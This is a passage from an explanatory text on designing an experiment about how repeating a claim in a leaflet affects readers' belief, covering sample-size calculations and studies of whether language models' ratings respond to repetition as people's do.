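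Testers have to record each repetition measure's predictions before they collect the ratings. A plain count predicts that going from four mentions to eight adds four times as much belief as going from one to two. The illustrative weight 1 + ln(*k*) predicts equal gains, since its values for one, two, four and eight mentions are 1, 1.69, 2.39 and 3.08. If belief falls at eight mentions, as it may when readers notice an attempt to persuade them, both measures are wrong for that kind of text. A measure that fits the first leaflet's ratings should then predict the ratings for a second leaflet on another subject.

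### How many readers the experiment needs

The required number depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two separate groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

**readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²**

Here *d* is the standardised difference. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Halving *d* quadruples the number of readers needed per group, from 98 at *d* = 0.4 to 392 at *d* = 0.2.

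Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, recommends 100 participants per group to detect an effect size of 0.4, which he considers a reasonable default in psychology. For repetition, 0.2 is a safer assumption. The average effect of repetition in the literature is close to 0.4, but it was only 0.17 in the few comparisons where different people rated the repeated and new statements, as they would in this test.

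Four repetition counts, two versions of the claim and two rating times make 16 groups, or 6,400 readers at 400 each. If the researchers only want to compare the average effect of one mention with that of eight, they can combine the true and false versions and both rating times, and recruit 400 readers for each count, or 1,600 in total. That smaller experiment would be much worse at showing whether repetition helps false claims more than true ones. Some readers in the delayed groups will also drop out, as they did in Hassan and Barber's experiments.

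Testing each step between counts separately takes many more readers than testing the overall trend. Suppose eight mentions raise belief by 0.4 standard deviations over one mention, and each doubling contributes equally. Each doubling then adds about 0.13 standard deviations, and detecting that difference between neighbouring groups takes about 880 readers per group. Fitting a straight line through all four groups (one, two, four and eight mentions) takes only about 90 per group, because every reader helps to estimate the slope. But a straight line could miss a rise followed by a fall, so the researchers would still have to look at each group's average.

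The liking ratings need large groups too. A small experiment could miss a real effect on liking. Brysbaert calculates that researchers need 430 people per group to show that an effect lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

Each reader could instead see several leaflets on different subjects, each with a different number of repetitions. Brysbaert's figure for an effect of 0.4 falls to 52 people in total when every participant gives both ratings in a comparison. But readers who see several repetitive leaflets in a row may work out what the experiment is about.

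### Whether language models can stand in for readers

A language model can rate thousands of statements in minutes, while recruiting thousands of readers is slow and expensive. But the model's ratings can replace readers' ratings only if repetition affects both in the same way.

Early evidence was encouraging. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated with text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete version of GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful a statement was), then rated another 32, half of which they had already seen. All the scales ran from 1 to 6.

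For statements in the middle of the scale, one earlier exposure raised truth ratings by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. The exposure didn't significantly raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment in either group. The effect on truth ratings disappeared in both groups when participants had rated the statement's truth the first time they saw it.

The details matched less well. People gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, while GPT-3 gave it 6.0. GPT-3's second prompt also listed its own earlier ratings, which was help that people didn't have.

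In a separate study of news articles, GPT-3's ratings varied about half as much as people's. For ratings of how persuasive an article was, the standard deviation was 0.72 for GPT-3 and 1.37 for people. An increase of 0.25 points would be a standardised difference of 0.35 for GPT-3 but 0.18 for people. Researchers who used GPT-3's ratings to plan an experiment would recruit about 130 readers per group when they needed about 470.

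In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer models with the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user and read five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts each appeared once. For each post, the model chose to share it, comment on it or do nothing. In the same conversation, it then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment.

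The researchers used ten sets of feeds for each statement and ran each set three times. They tested three of the models at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and GPT-5-nano at one. That produced 336,000 ratings, of which they discarded 155. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones:

| Rating | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
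|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret these results as four different patterns. Gemma showed an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more, which looks more like a mere exposure effect. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, while its other ratings fell. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and lowered its ratings of how interesting the statements were.

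Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Gemma may be the most realistic choice for simulating misinformation, but its pattern differs from that of people in Griffin and colleagues' experiment, whose ratings rose only for truth. Gemma's sentiment ratings also rose, by 0.70, so a general shift toward favourable ratings could explain much of the rise in its truth ratings. On truth ratings alone, Gemma and Qwen would have looked almost identical.

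The size of the effect also depended on the statement. According to the researchers' regression for Gemma at the higher temperature, repetition would raise a truth rating of 2 by about 1.6 points and a rating of 6 by about 0.1. The choice of posts in the feeds accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as the choice of statement. So a simulated result from one leaflet could change if the surrounding sentences changed.

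Temperature made no significant difference, and repeated runs gave practically identical ratings. Extra runs therefore add almost no information about how different readers would respond, so running a model 1,000 times on one leaflet is not like asking 1,000 people.

The contrast with the 2023 result doesn't show that newer models respond less like people. GPT-3 received each statement once in a rating task, whereas the newer models received it five times in a news feed. The newer study also tested only small models and collected no human ratings. It compared five exposures with none, so it can't show how belief changes between one mention and eight. All five feeds stayed in the model's input while it rated the statements, so the experiment doesn't represent a reader who returns a week later having forgotten most of the leaflet.

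Simulated readers can help researchers prepare an experiment by revealing confusing instructions, statements that get the highest rating even without repetition, and errors in the analysis code. They can't validate a repetition measure for people, because the answer depends on the choice of model. A builder would conclude that repetition strongly increases belief if they used Gemma, but that it has no effect if they used GPT-5-nano. They would need ratings from people to learn which conclusion is right for the residents of Eastmere.

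A simulation is direct evidence when the actual reader is a language model. If residents ask a chatbot whether the pool makes a profit, and the chatbot reads Text C before answering, the builder can test that chatbot with one, two, four and eight mentions of the claim. The result would apply to that model and that kind of text, and the builder would have to repeat the test when the model changed.
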